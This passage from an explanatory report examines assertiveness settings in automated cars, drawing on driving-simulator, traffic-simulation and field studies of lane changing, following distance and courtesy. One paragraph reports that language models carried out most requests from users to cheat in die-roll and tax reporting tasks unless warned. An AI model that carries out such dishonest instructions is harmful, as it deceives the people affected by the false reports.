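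Other explanations fit less well. In a second study, with 801 participants, those assigned a machine could decline to use it. About half of them delegated whichever control they had, and the honesty figures came out almost the same, which suggests that vague controls do not simply attract people who like cheating. Misunderstanding also seems an unlikely explanation, at least for the training data, because a separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly what the machine would do with each set. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead of the count of honest participants, which could exaggerate the effect because a dial with seven positions invites people to settle somewhere in the middle.

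The form of a control may therefore matter as much as its presence. If Tesla's Mad Max profile drove the same way but were labeled "move over even if the driver behind has to brake", some of the people who happily choose it would probably hesitate. They would learn nothing new about their own trip, but they would have to state what they were asking the car to do to someone else. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that let users easily claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret their choices.

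The comparison is limited because most people recognise a false report of a die roll as a lie, while many regard hurried driving as normal. Drivers may therefore feel less guilt for a vague label to ease. A direct test would offer similar drivers the same range of behaviour, with labels that either run from calm to hurried or state the gap in metres and its effect on the car behind.

People can also choose dishonest agents when they have clear information about them. In a supplementary study, participants chose among human or machine agents after seeing each one's past reports of die rolls. They preferred the dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The collective-risk experiment had a better outcome, perhaps because a selfish agent there endangered its owner's own money, while a false report of a die roll costs the other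 participants nothing. A driving profile falls between these cases because a clash at a ramp delays the user too, while a successful cut-in delays only the other driver.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent complies. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, people hired as agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die game and 60 per cent in a version about tax, unless the researchers added warnings. Similarly, a chauffeur might refuse to push into a queue of cars, but a car with a Mad Max profile would not refuse unless the manufacturer had built in a limit.

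### Late for work

The simulator participants were not in a hurry, so their preferences may not apply to people who are running late, for whom Tesla recommends its fastest profile. In the study by Basu and colleagues, preferences changed even from one manoeuvre to the next, so they probably change under time pressure too.

Whether this makes matters worse depends on how many people are late at once. In the one-slot example, a user gains by insisting if the slot is worth more to them than pC, where p is the share of users who insist and C is the loss from a clash. Suppose C is again 16, and a quarter of users are late and value the slot at 8 seconds, while everyone else values it at 4. If only the late users insist, pC is 4, so they gain by insisting and the rest have no reason to join them.

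A quarter of users still insist, but now the slot tends to go to those who need it. The average payoff is about 2.4 seconds, close to the 2.5 users would get if everybody yielded. If a quarter of users insist regardless of whether they are late, the average is only 2. A setting that people raise when late and lower afterwards therefore does much less harm than one they raise once and forget to lower. Tesla starts each drive in the last profile selected, which makes it easy to forget.

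If everybody in the morning rush is late and values the slot at 8 seconds, half of them insist, and clashes rise from 1 in 16 encounters to 1 in 4.

### Rivals who take the gap

Simulated traffic also leaves out people who take advantage of courteous drivers. In Schrum and colleagues' experiment, the highway had little traffic, and nobody in another car could learn that a participant's vehicle always gave way. On a real road, when a driver leaves a long gap ahead, one car after another may move into it.

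In the cruise-control study, when drivers using the 1.6- and 2.2-second settings switched the system off with a car in front, the actual gap was usually shorter than the one they had chosen. Nowakowski and colleagues suggest that another car may have cut in, but they did not check the video. At the 1.1-second setting, drivers mostly switched off when the gap was as long as they had chosen or longer. If cut-ins are the cause, some drivers may have chosen the shortest setting to keep other cars from cutting in, not to get ahead. That would be one step of an arms race, and researchers could look for it by checking whether drivers choose a shorter gap soon after another car cuts in.

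### Who buys the car first

The people in these studies are unlike the first buyers of automated cars. Basu and colleagues recruited students, and half of Schrum and colleagues' 24 participants came from the researchers' own organisations. People who buy a self-driving feature early presumably trust the technology more than most people do.

Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* describes research by Nojoumian and Craig in which people who trusted or somewhat trusted AI and self-driving cars, unlike the other groups, wanted a car about as aggressive as their own driving. The calming effect that Basu and colleagues found may therefore be weakest among the first customers. Early figures on how often owners choose a fast profile could then overstate its popularity once more cautious people own such cars. Until then, the figures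 would still describe the cars that other drivers meet.

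## Lane changing in simulated traffic and when it becomes a dilemma

Changing lanes to get ahead can slow traffic for everyone, speed it up, or make no difference, depending largely on how crowded the road is. Much of the evidence comes from computer simulations by Jun Tanimoto's group at Kyushu University in Japan, which has modeled traffic as a game between drivers since 2009. In most of these simulations, drivers differ only in whether they change lanes, so the simulated assertiveness setting has just two positions.

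### A road made of cells

A *cellular automaton* is a model that divides space into cells and time into steps, and updates the cells by fixed rules. In a traffic version, the road is a row of cells, and each cell is either empty or holds one car. A car's speed is the number of cells it moves per step, from 0 to 5. Simão and Wardil (2020), in *Social dilemma in traffic with heterogeneous drivers*, describe a simple and well-studied version, the Nagel-Schreckenberg model. In each step, every car follows four rules:

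1. It speeds up by 1, unless it is already at top speed.
2. If it would hit the car ahead, it slows down until its speed equals the number of empty cells in front of it.
3. With a fixed probability, it slows down by 1 at random, as a driver might on a bad patch of road.
4. It moves forward by its speed.

The road forms a ring, so the number of cars stays the same. *Density* is the share of cells that hold a car. *Flow* is the number of cars that pass a given point per step, which equals density times average speed.

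Without random slowing, all cars can drive at top speed as long as each has five empty cells ahead, which is possible up to a density of 1/6. At that density, flow peaks at 5/6 of a car per step. At a higher density c, there are only (1 − c)/c empty cells per car, so the average speed falls to (1 − c)/c cells per step and flow falls to 1 − c. Random slowing adds jams that have no visible cause, because when one car slows, the car behind it brakes, and the braking travels backwards.

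The Kyushu group uses a more realistic version, whose rules are in Kukida's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Analytic studies on social dilemma structures observed in urban traffic flow*. Stopped cars are slow to start again, and drivers usually take account of the two cars ahead. How often a car slows at random depends on its situation. A car with at least 15 empty cells in front does so in 0.1 per cent of steps, but this rises to 99 per cent if the gap is smaller and the car is faster than the one ahead.

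A good traffic model should also reproduce the *metastable* flow seen on real highways. This is fast, heavy traffic that lasts only until something disturbs it. Flow then drops and does not recover by itself.

### How speeds become payoffs

The group's standard road has two lanes of 500 cells each. Some drivers are "cooperators", who never leave their lane. The others are "defectors", who change lanes if they are about to catch up with the car ahead, would not catch up with the car ahead in the other lane, and would not be hit by the car behind in that lane. The last condition is lenient enough that a defector can move in with no empty cell between it and the car behind if both are going equally fast.

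The researchers fix the share of cooperators, run the simulation, and record the average speed of each type. They repeat this for shares ranging from no cooperators to all cooperators. A driver's payoff is the average speed of their type, and society's payoff is the traffic flow. If defectors are faster at every share, the researchers conclude that drivers would keep switching to lane changing until no cooperators remained.

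They then look for the share of cooperators that gives the highest flow. The drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma if flow is highest when everyone cooperates, but if it is highest when everyone changes lanes, acting in self-interest also serves the common good.

### Cutting in before a lane closure

The group first studied a road that narrows from two lanes to one. Yamauchi and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma there in 2009, and Nakata, Yamauchi and colleagues found it again with a different traffic model in *Dilemma game structure hidden in traffic flow at a bottleneck* (2010). Cooperators always drove in the lane that stayed open. Defectors used whichever lane had fewer cars and, if they were in the closing lane, cut in just before it ended. Defecting made the jam worse in dense traffic, but there was no dilemma in light traffic or in full jams.

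Nakata and colleagues suggested that drivers in the open lane should firmly refuse to let others in. If cutting in seldom works, fewer drivers will disrupt the open lane. Under this remedy, cooperative drivers would also be assertive, but in defending their place rather than in cutting in.

### A road without a bottleneck

Drivers obviously conflict at a lane closure, so the group next asked whether lane changes alone could cause a dilemma. In *Traffic flow analysis on whether lane-change brings a social dilemma*, Kukida, Tanimoto and Hagishima (2011) simulated an open road, where cars enter at one end and leave at the other. They found a prisoner's dilemma where flow was high. Where small stop-and-go jams were starting to form, lane changes increased the flow because cars filled gaps that would otherwise have stayed empty.

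On the open road, both types of driver in the prisoner's dilemma were fastest when everyone changed lanes, even though flow was then at its lowest. Since flow is density times speed, there must have been fewer cars on the road. The cars that lost out were those that never got onto the road, and the average speed doesn't include them. Kukida and colleagues attributed this result to their use of speed as the payoff and considered it irrelevant to the underlying game. But it affects who would support a limit on lane changing, since drivers already on the road would gain nothing from one.

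A ring road avoids this problem, because with a fixed number of cars, a lower flow always means a lower average speed. Tanimoto, Kukida and colleagues (2014) simulated a ring road in *Traffic Flow Simulation Dovetailed with Evolutionary Game Theory* and found that the type of game changed with density.

| Density | Share of cooperators that gives the highest flow | Type of game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Makes no difference | No game |
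| 0.141 | None | Lane changing is good for all |
| 0.155 | All | Weak prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.179 | None | Lane changing is good for all |
| 0.194 | More than half, but not all | Close to a prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.211 | All | Weak prisoner's dilemma, but more severe than at 0.155 |
| 0.244 | Less than half, but not none | Mild relative of the prisoner's dilemma |
| 0.6 | None | Lane changing is good for all |

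At densities of 0.141 and above, self-interest leads every driver to change lanes. Whether this leaves them worse off depends on the density, and even in the worst cases traffic flow falls by at most about a tenth.

The alternating results between densities of 0.141 and 0.211 are hard to explain as a property of real roads. Going from 155 cars on the two lanes (a density of 0.155) to 179 (0.179) reverses the result for lane changing. Kukida's thesis notes that at medium densities the cars' starting positions can determine whether traffic settles into metastable flow or a jam, which may account for some of the switching. The broad pattern, that dilemmas appear at medium densities but not in very light traffic or deep jams, is more believable than any single row.

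### Why the dilemma appears near peak flow

On a nearly empty road, cars already travel at top speed and seldom need to change lanes. In a jam, a car that moves into a gap gains a little and uses road that would otherwise stay empty. Between these extremes, flow is high only because many cars are driving fast and close together, and a single lane change can set off a wave of braking. Tanimoto and colleagues found metastable flow when all drivers kept their lane, but none when all were willing to change. At these intermediate densities, a driver surrounded by other cars also has a strong reason to change lanes.

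Simão and Wardil found a similar dilemma on a one-lane road where defectors overtook by briefly using an empty oncoming lane. At a density of 0.18, defectors were faster than cooperators whatever the share of defectors. As more drivers overtook, the average speed fell when cars slowed at random 5 per cent of the time, but rose when they did so 20 per cent of the time.

The harm came when the overtaking car returned to its lane and the car behind had to brake sharply. The braking spread through many cars if random slowing was rare, but stayed local if it was common. The dilemma also appeared in a more realistic model, provided that cars took much longer to regain speed than to lose it.

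Without random slowing, the loss can be calculated exactly. At a density of 1/6, a ring of cooperators has a flow of 0.83. A ring of defectors falls into a repeating pattern in which cars overtake and force each other to brake, and flow drops to about 0.58, or 30 per cent less. But even a few cooperators eventually break up this pattern and restore the higher flow.

These results suggest that the most orderly traffic may be the easiest to disrupt. If automated cars slow down at random less often than people do, they could create the conditions in which overtaking harms everyone, though Simão and Wardil did not test this. Their explanation also implies that how hard the car behind has to brake matters more than the number of manoeuvres.

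### Drivers who block, speed or tailgate

In *Complex traffic flow that allows lane-changing and hampering intrinsically contains social-dilemma structures*, Iwamura and Tanimoto simulate drivers who respond when a car within seven cells ahead signals a lane change. Some speed up by 1 to block it, even if this takes them above the normal top speed, and others slow down by 1 to let it in. Drivers also differ in whether they change lanes themselves, which makes four types of driver.

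Drivers who kept their lane and let others in became less common at all three densities the researchers mapped in detail. At a density of 0.1, there was no dilemma. At 0.22, near the peak of flow, several types of driver survived together, as in the game of chicken. Flow would have been highest if everyone had kept their lane and blocked others, since nobody would have tried to change lanes and so nobody would have been blocked.

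At 0.5, lane-keeping blockers took over completely, and flow was at its lowest. In dense traffic, some lane changing is useful because it evens out the two lanes. Blockers prevent this and benefit from doing so.

This complicates the advice to refuse cars that cut in before a lane closure. Blocking could still help there because the road layout is different, but it is not harmless in general. It also means that a driver who never changes lanes may still be assertive. A car that stays in its lane but closes the gap whenever someone signals would count as perfectly cooperative in the 2014 ring-road study.

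Tanimoto, Fujiki and colleagues (2014), in *Dangerous drivers foster social dilemma structures hidden behind a traffic flow*, made the defectors ignore the rules on both lane changing and maximum speed. They again found prisoner's dilemmas or closely related games in fairly dense traffic. This is the closest the group has come to simulating a profile like Mad Max.

The most recent study in the series, *A dilemma study of the traffic flow system* by Sueyoshi, Hossain and Tanimoto (2025), adds tailgaters who press the car ahead until it moves over. A driver in this model may change lanes because of a tailgater, so counting lane changes as defection would partly blame the wrong person. The researchers compared four ways of defining cooperators and defectors, and found prisoner's dilemmas or near-dilemmas of varying strength, measured by the *social efficiency deficit*. *Social efficiency deficit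 deciphers social dilemmas* defines this as what an actor could gain if the population moved from the outcome it evolves towards to the one that is best for society.

### Automated cars as a stag hunt

The group has also studied the choice between using an automated car and driving oneself. In *Automated vehicle control systems need to solve social dilemmas to be disseminated*, Tanimoto, Futamata and Tanaka (2020) simulated a mix of human drivers and two kinds of automated car. One kind had ordinary adaptive cruise control, and the other had the cooperative version, which lets cars form platoons. They treated automated cars as cooperators and human drivers as defectors.

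When automated cars were rare, human drivers had shorter travel times than automated cars. But traffic as a whole flowed best when every car was automated, which makes this a stag hunt. The researchers concluded that automated cars could not spread through a population of human drivers starting from a single car.

Platooning is a likely reason, because a car can join a platoon only if its neighbours have the system too. If cars mix at random, a car with the system will find another directly ahead one time in twenty when 5% of cars have it, and four times in five when 80% do.

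The policy problem in this game is getting enough cars automated, because after that drivers have a selfish reason to switch too. A temporary subsidy or a lane reserved for automated cars might therefore be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, a temporary measure would fail because drivers would be tempted to defect again once it ended.

The prediction that automated cars cannot spread from a small start depends on the assumption that people care only about travel time. But someone may pay for an automated car because driving is tiring, even if the trip takes a little longer. Enough such buyers could make automated cars common enough to save time as well.

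### From simulated drivers to real users

The simulated drivers in the ring-road study do not learn. The researchers infer from the average speeds what drivers would choose if they copied whoever was doing better. Real users cannot see these averages, and the differences are small. At a density of 0.211, the speeds of both types stayed between 3.7 and 4.2 cells per step, so the faster type would save at most a little over a minute on a ten-minute trip. Users may never notice such an advantage, or they may overestimate it because they remember the cars they passed.

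Many people also prefer a calm car, as the previous section described, so drivers in a real population may never all change lanes. The simulations are still informative about mixed populations, but the harm need not grow steadily with the number of defectors. At 0.211, flow has a second, smaller peak when few drivers cooperate.

The two driver types are also simpler than a real assertiveness setting. A defector changes lanes whenever the conditions are met, while a real setting could require a larger gap or a greater gain in speed. Other researchers have modelled following distance and courtesy on a continuous scale.

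Cars in these models cannot crash either. Including crashes would make lane changes less beneficial, both to the drivers who make them and to others, and might eliminate some of the cases in which lane changing is good for everyone. *Estimating the Social Gap With a Game Theory Model of Lane Changing* weighs safety against time saved and still finds a "social gap" in lane changes that drivers make by choice.

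### Measurements on real roads

Field studies confirm that lane changes affect the cars behind, but not always for the worse. On urban expressways at 80 to 90 per cent of capacity, *Analyzing the delays of target lane vehicles caused by vehicle lane-changing operation* found that one lane change delayed the following vehicles by 3.9 to 9.5 seconds, and recommended banning lane changes in such traffic. *Empirical study of lane-changing behavior on three Chinese freeways* (Guo, Wu and Zhu, 2018) found that the effect on nearby traffic lasted about 15 to 30 seconds. However, *车辆换道的时空影响分析* found that lane changes increased flow by 2.5 per cent in the lane the car left and 5.2 per cent in the lane it joined. Traffic density may explain the disagreement, since in the simulations it determines whether lane changes help or hinder traffic.

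Kukida collected data to check the group's own models. Kukida writes that earlier field studies were not enough to validate lane-changing models, because none had measured flow, lane use and lane changes together. Three webcams on a rooftop recorded an urban expressway in Fukuoka over six days in 2012. Lane changes became less frequent as density rose, except for a spike just below the density at which traffic slowed down. Kukida suggests that drivers were changing lanes to keep up their speed as congestion set in. That fits the simulated dilemma, but the spike consists of 16 lane changes, and the video cannot show whether they helped cause the slowdown or were a reaction to it.

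A much larger dataset suggests that dilemmas are uncommon. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) analysed 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's vehicles in several US cities. They classed the car changing lanes and the car behind it as cooperative or defective, using measures such as how sharply the first car crossed the line and how hard the second one accelerated. They then estimated payoffs that would explain the behaviour. The car changing lanes faced a dilemma in about 4 per cent of cases and the car behind in about 11 per cent. Most of these were stag hunts or prisoner's dilemmas, and chicken was rare.

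When Chung and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate drivers who imitate their more successful neighbours, cooperation increased over time, whatever the share of automated cars. In the Kyushu simulations, by contrast, drivers drifted towards defection. But Chung and colleagues had no recordings of two automated cars interacting, so they had to assume how the cars would behave. They also warn that the Waymo data contain inaccuracies, and present the work mainly as a method.

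Tanimoto's group counts any driver willing to change lanes as a defector, whereas Chung and colleagues compare gentle and forceful ways of carrying out a change that has already begun. Their payoffs also cover only two cars at a time, so they would not reflect a braking wave that reaches the tenth car back.

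## Following distance and courtesy as continuous settings

Researchers have closely studied two continuous assertiveness settings: the gap a car keeps behind the vehicle ahead, and the weight it gives to other drivers when deciding whether to change lanes. The value that suits the user best may not suit everyone else, although a more assertive following distance sometimes benefits other drivers.

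### How many cars a lane can carry

Suppose every car in a lane drives at speed v and keeps a time gap of T seconds behind the next. Each car then takes up its own length L, a small gap s that it keeps even at a standstill, and another vT metres of road. Dividing the total by v gives the time between one car and the next, T + (L + s)/v seconds, so the lane carries

3600 / (T + (L + s)/v) vehicles an hour

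The table applies this to a speed of 30 m/s (67 mph), with cars 5 metres long and a standstill gap of 2 metres.

| Time gap T (seconds) | Lane capacity (vehicles an hour) | Distance between cars (metres) | Gap on each side of a car that merges into the middle (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4,320 | 20 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 2,920 | 32 | 0.45 |
| 1.6 | 1,960 | 50 | 0.75 |
| 2.2 | 1,480 | 68 | 1.05 |

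A lane where every driver chooses a 1.0-second gap carries almost twice as many cars as one where every driver chooses 2.2 seconds. If settings differ, the flow depends only on the average gap, so an even mix of 1.0 and 2.2 seconds carries 1,960 cars an hour, the same as a lane where everyone chooses 1.6.

In a full lane, a driver's choice of gap has a large effect on other people. A driver who keeps 2.2 seconds instead of 1.0 passes every point on the road 1.2 seconds later, and so does each car queueing behind. With 500 cars in the queue, the delay to others totals ten minutes, while the driver loses 1.2 seconds. Because shortening the gap saves the driver so little time, users who think only of themselves may leave more room than is best for road capacity. The commuters who mostly picked the shortest gap available may have been helping the traffic behind them.

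The choice of setting doesn't limit traffic on a quiet road. If only 1,000 cars an hour want to use the lane, every setting in the table leaves enough capacity.

The formula also leaves out safety. If the car ahead brakes to a stop and the follower brakes just as hard but t seconds later, the follower needs a gap of at least vt metres to avoid a collision. At 30 m/s, the 32-metre gap at the 1.0-second setting allows a delay of just under 1.1 seconds. A cruise-control system may react faster, but a person who has to notice a problem and take over may not. A crash would also close the lane, and the formula does not subtract the cars this would hold up.

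Short gaps also make merging harder near ramps. A car that merges into the middle of a 1.0-second gap ends up less than half a second from both neighbours, and the driver behind will probably brake to restore the distance. The setting that lets the most cars through between junctions may therefore work badly at the junctions.

### When braking grows down the line

A line of cars is *string stable* if a small change of speed at the front fades as it passes from car to car. If the line is string unstable, the change grows, and a driver far back may have to brake hard even though the front car slowed only a little. These growing disturbances can produce "phantom" traffic jams, which have no visible cause.

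Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. A lead car drove at prescribed speeds, and a test car followed with its adaptive cruise control on. The researchers recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving and fitted a simple model to each car:

acceleration = k₁ × (actual gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

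The desired gap grows with the time gap T, and the model includes a short sensor delay. The numbers k₁ and k₂ describe how strongly the car responds to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed. With the fitted values, all seven models were string unstable.

Gunter and colleagues then checked one model on the road, with seven identical cars following a leader. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the disturbance grew by a little over 20 per cent per car, reaching 25 mph by the end of the line, at which point the last car's cruise control switched itself off. An earlier study of a luxury electric car, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019), also found string instability, but its simulations suggested that such a system might still reduce some disturbances in lines of up to 15 cars.

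A longer time gap helps. Without the sensor delay, each follower's speed swings stay no larger than those of the car ahead, at every frequency, only if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

Gunter and colleagues give an example of an unstable system with k₁ and k₂ both at 0.2 and T at 1.5 seconds. The left side is then 1.05, well short of 2. A driver could make the line stable by raising T to about 2.3 seconds, but this would cut the lane's capacity to around 1,400 cars an hour. The manufacturer could instead leave T at 1.5 and raise k₂ to a little over 0.5, so that the car responds more strongly to differences in speed. Real systems have delays, so they would need a larger margin.

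The driver's button usually changes T but not k₁ or k₂. The manufacturer's choice of k₁ and k₂ therefore partly determines whether a short gap helps or harms the traffic behind. Drivers cannot easily tell which it does, because a car in the middle of an unstable line may brake only slightly harder than the one in front.

### One car that calms the traffic behind it

Cruise control can also damp stop-and-go waves. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 metres around. In one experiment, a wave formed within about a minute and a half, although the track had no obstacles. A single controlled car later damped it.

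The CIRCLES project tested this idea on a public motorway in November 2022, when its researchers put 100 cars with modified cruise control into traffic on Interstate 24 in Nashville, Tennessee. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) explains that the modified systems also used estimates of the traffic further ahead. A car with this information can slow down before it reaches a slow patch, whereas an ordinary system would close the gap and then brake.

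*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports a test of one controlled Toyota in rush-hour traffic. Researchers used 276 roadside cameras to reconstruct the movements of the surrounding cars. The controlled car reduced the variance of speeds by around 50 per cent in the traffic up to 600 metres behind it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one car, and traffic waves also form and fade on their own. Vanderbilt University's *CIRCLES* summarises the whole experiment as showing that controlled cars can smooth these waves when they make up about 5 per cent of traffic.

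The figures for fuel are less direct, because neither is a measurement of fuel saved on Interstate 24. The project aimed to make motorway traffic at least 10 per cent more energy-efficient. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fuel savings of over 15 per cent for a controller developed for the same motorway, but in simulations with large traffic waves.

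Most of the benefit of wave-damping goes to other drivers. At 10 m/s, with a 1.5-second gap, each car takes up 22 metres, so 600 metres of one lane holds about 27 cars. The owner of the controlled car gets a smoother ride but leaves room for other drivers to cut in, which may be annoying. Few users might choose such a setting, but few need to if 5 per cent of traffic is enough. One large manufacturer could probably reach that share by making wave-damping part of its ordinary cruise control and leaving it out of the driver's menu.

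### Courtesy as a number

Lane changing needs a different scale. Treiber and Kesting (2009), in *Modeling Lane-Changing Decisions with MOBIL*, present a rule whose name stands for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". The rule compares how fast each affected car could accelerate with and without the lane change. A car changes lane if

own gain + p × (followers' gain) > threshold

The followers are the car behind in the new lane, which often has to brake, and the car behind in the old lane, which often gets more room. The *politeness factor* p sets how much their gains or losses count. At p = 0 the driver ignores them, and at p = 1 the followers' acceleration counts as much as the driver's own. The threshold prevents lane changes for trivial advantages.

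A separate safety rule forbids any lane change that would make the car behind in the new lane brake harder than a fixed limit, typically 4 m/s². The politeness setting does not affect this limit. A car's maximum braking is about 9 m/s².

Suppose a lane change would let a car accelerate by an extra 0.8 m/s². The new follower would lose 1.7 and the old follower would gain 0.3, a net loss of 1.4. With a threshold of 0.2, the car moves over if

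0.8 − 1.4p > 0.2

which holds when p is below about 0.43. A driver with p at 0.3 takes the gap, and a driver with p at 0.5 stays put. If the new follower would have to brake at 5 m/s², neither of them may go.

Politeness can also cause lane changes. Suppose a fast car is close behind a slow one, and moving over would reduce the slow car's acceleration by 0.1 m/s² and increase the fast car's by 1.0 m/s². With the same threshold, the slow car moves aside if p is above 0.3. Treiber and Kesting describe this as a "pushy" driver inducing the car ahead to get out of the way, much like the tailgaters in the latest Kyushu simulations.

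A setting of p = 1 would be best for society if the effects stopped at the two followers and acceleration captured everything drivers care about. But in dense traffic, the first follower's braking can force drivers much further back to brake too, so even a driver at p = 1 may underestimate the harm.

Georgantas (2016), in *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing*, tested how the setting affects its user. The study simulated about 9 km of a Dutch motorway with two on-ramps, two off-ramps and a point where one lane ends, calibrated to a real morning rush hour. Georgantas picked 48 cars and applied the MOBIL rule to only one at a time. Each car repeated its trip with values of p from 0.1 to 0.9 and thresholds from 0.2 to 2.2 m/s².

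Low politeness often shortened the car's own trip, especially when the threshold was also low, but for some cars it made little difference. One car that entered in light traffic took between 380 and 420 seconds whatever its settings, and another, in congestion, finished fairly quickly with nearly all settings.

A polite car can get stuck where a lane ends. With politeness p at 0.4 and the threshold at 1.0, one car stood still at the end of the closing lane for about 40 seconds because it found no acceptable gap. With both values at 0.1, the same car changed lanes more often and did not get stuck. Because both values changed, politeness may not be the only cause.

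For many of these cars, then, a low p was the best setting for the car itself. Georgantas did not measure the effect on other traffic, so the thesis cannot show whether a low p was also best for everyone. It also cannot show what happens when thousands of drivers choose a low p. A car that gains by moving into gaps left by ordinary drivers may gain less when the drivers around it do the same.

### An angle between selfish and generous

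Psychologists have another way to put courtesy on a scale. *Social value orientation* describes how a person weighs their own reward against someone else's, and expresses it as an angle. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, applied it to driving. If φ is the angle, a driver tries to maximise

cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other driver's reward

| Orientation | Angle | Weight on own reward | Weight on the other's reward |
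|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 90° | 0 | 1 |
| Prosocial | 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Egoistic | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| Competitive | −45° | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The reward can include speed, comfort and distance from other cars. For angles between 0° and 90°, the ratio of the two weights, tan φ, works much like MOBIL's politeness factor, p. The value of 0.43 in the lane-change example corresponds to an angle of about 23°. Unlike the usual range of p, the angle can also represent a competitive driver, who will give up some of their own reward to make another driver worse off.

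Schwarting and colleagues first used the angle to predict what drivers would do. They took 92 merges from recordings of a Californian highway and estimated each driver's angle from the car's movement. In their baseline model, each car treats the others as obstacles that keep their lane. Compared with this baseline, modelling drivers as egoistic players in a game reduced the error in predicted positions by 5 per cent. Giving each driver the single best-fitting angle reduced it by 18 per cent, and letting the angle change during the merge reduced it by 25 per cent.

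Merging drivers were more competitive, on average, than drivers already in the lane. In one merge, a driver in the lane first refused to make room and looked egoistic. A few seconds later the driver dropped back, which raised the estimated angle, then closed the gap after the other car had merged and looked egoistic again. An angle that changes this fast reflects the traffic situation at that moment more than the driver's personality. This also suggests a difficulty for a dashboard control that lets a user pick one angle for the whole trip, because these drivers did not keep to one angle.

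Schwarting and colleagues mentioned that a user could enter an automated car's angle directly, or that the car could adjust it itself, for instance by becoming more competitive while merging. They expected cooperation to help traffic as a whole and wrote that congestion would increase if all drivers were purely selfish.

### Courtesy without faster traffic

Some of the same researchers later tested that expectation in *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (Buckman, Karaman and Rus, 2023). They simulated 24 cars that each planned their own route through highway traffic while taking the others' likely responses into account. Every car was either egoistic, with an angle near 0°, or prosocial, at 45°. They ran the same traffic with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent prosocial cars, from ten different starting arrangements, and compared average speeds with the all-egoistic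 case.

Raising the share of prosocial cars did not make traffic significantly faster overall. Buckman and colleagues suggest that cars lost time when they slowed down or moved aside for others. As the prosocial share rose, the cars that stayed egoistic got faster, while the speed of those that stayed prosocial changed little. Drivers who wanted to go fast benefited more than slow ones, particularly when half the cars were prosocial.

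In a smaller experiment with eight cars and twice the density, courtesy made traffic slower, most of all at a prosocial share of 50 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the cars having no room to use the openings that others made for them.

These results don't fit the prisoner's dilemma well. An egoistic setting looks attractive because egoistic cars benefit from other people's courtesy. But a population of egoists does about as well as a population of prosocial drivers, so the temptation to choose an egoistic setting does little collective harm. The experiment does not quite settle what an individual should choose, because Buckman and colleagues compared cars that kept their setting while the others changed, and did not report how much a car would gain by switching.

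The set-up may have left little room for courtesy to help. The cars' preferred speeds ranged only from 11.2 to 13.4 m/s, so even the fastest driver, stuck behind the slowest, could gain no more than 20 per cent in speed. Speed was also the only measure, so the averages miss the benefit to a driver who never has to brake sharply because others make room.

### Too timid to merge

At the other end of the scale, a car can wait for such a large gap that it delays traffic. SUMO, a traffic simulator, has a parameter for how small a gap a driver will accept when changing lanes. The default is 1, and a lower value makes the driver wait for a larger gap.

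Pelizza, Orsini and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of automated vehicles lane-changing behavior on urban network efficiency*, used it to model a district of Hannover, Germany, with 84 intersections. They set the parameter to 1.0, 1.3 or 1.6 for human drivers and 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 for automated cars, using values that earlier work had calibrated with data from a Hyundai technical centre. The automated cars followed other cars exactly as human drivers did, so any difference came from how they changed lanes. The researchers raised the automated share from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

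With only automated cars on the road, the average trip took 7.35 per cent, or about 21 seconds, longer. The maximum flow, measured with artificially heavy traffic, fell by 3.65 per cent. The automated cars made fewer lane changes because they waited longer for a gap, even though Pelizza and colleagues had also set them to change lanes more readily for a gain in speed.

In every mix of cars, the cautious ones were slower than the rest. Over this range, an owner who turned up the assertiveness would probably arrive sooner and hold up fewer people, so private and social interests seem to align. The comparison does not cover safety, which larger gaps may improve.

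Yan, König and Burgard (2024), in *Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving*, simulated a much more timid car at a motorway ramp. They set the assertiveness parameter to 0.1, removed the car's tendency to change lanes to gain speed, and made its acceleration and braking gentler. In total, 3,500 vehicles an hour entered the simulation.

When 5 per cent of the cars were automated, the automated cars on the ramp began to queue for a gap. Human drivers went around them and forced their way in, which slowed the cars on the motorway. The queue grew with the share of automated cars until it blocked the merging lane and trapped the human drivers too. With 80 per cent automated cars, only about 30 per cent of the vehicles in the ramp lane got through before the simulation ended.

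Timidity is clearly bad here for the user and for everyone behind. Yan and colleagues solved the problem by training a driving policy for automated cars near the junction, not by making the cars on the ramp pushier. They rewarded the policy for getting vehicles through, and a car already on the motorway could then make room for a merging one by changing lanes or slowing down. At the 80 per cent share, the policy tripled the number of ramp vehicles that got through, while automated cars on the motorway took slightly longer.

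With SUMO's default assertiveness, the same kind of policy achieved much less. At the same traffic volume, it raised the share of all vehicles that got through from 96.5 to 97.1 per cent. Making room for others helps far more when they will not push in than when they can find a gap by themselves.

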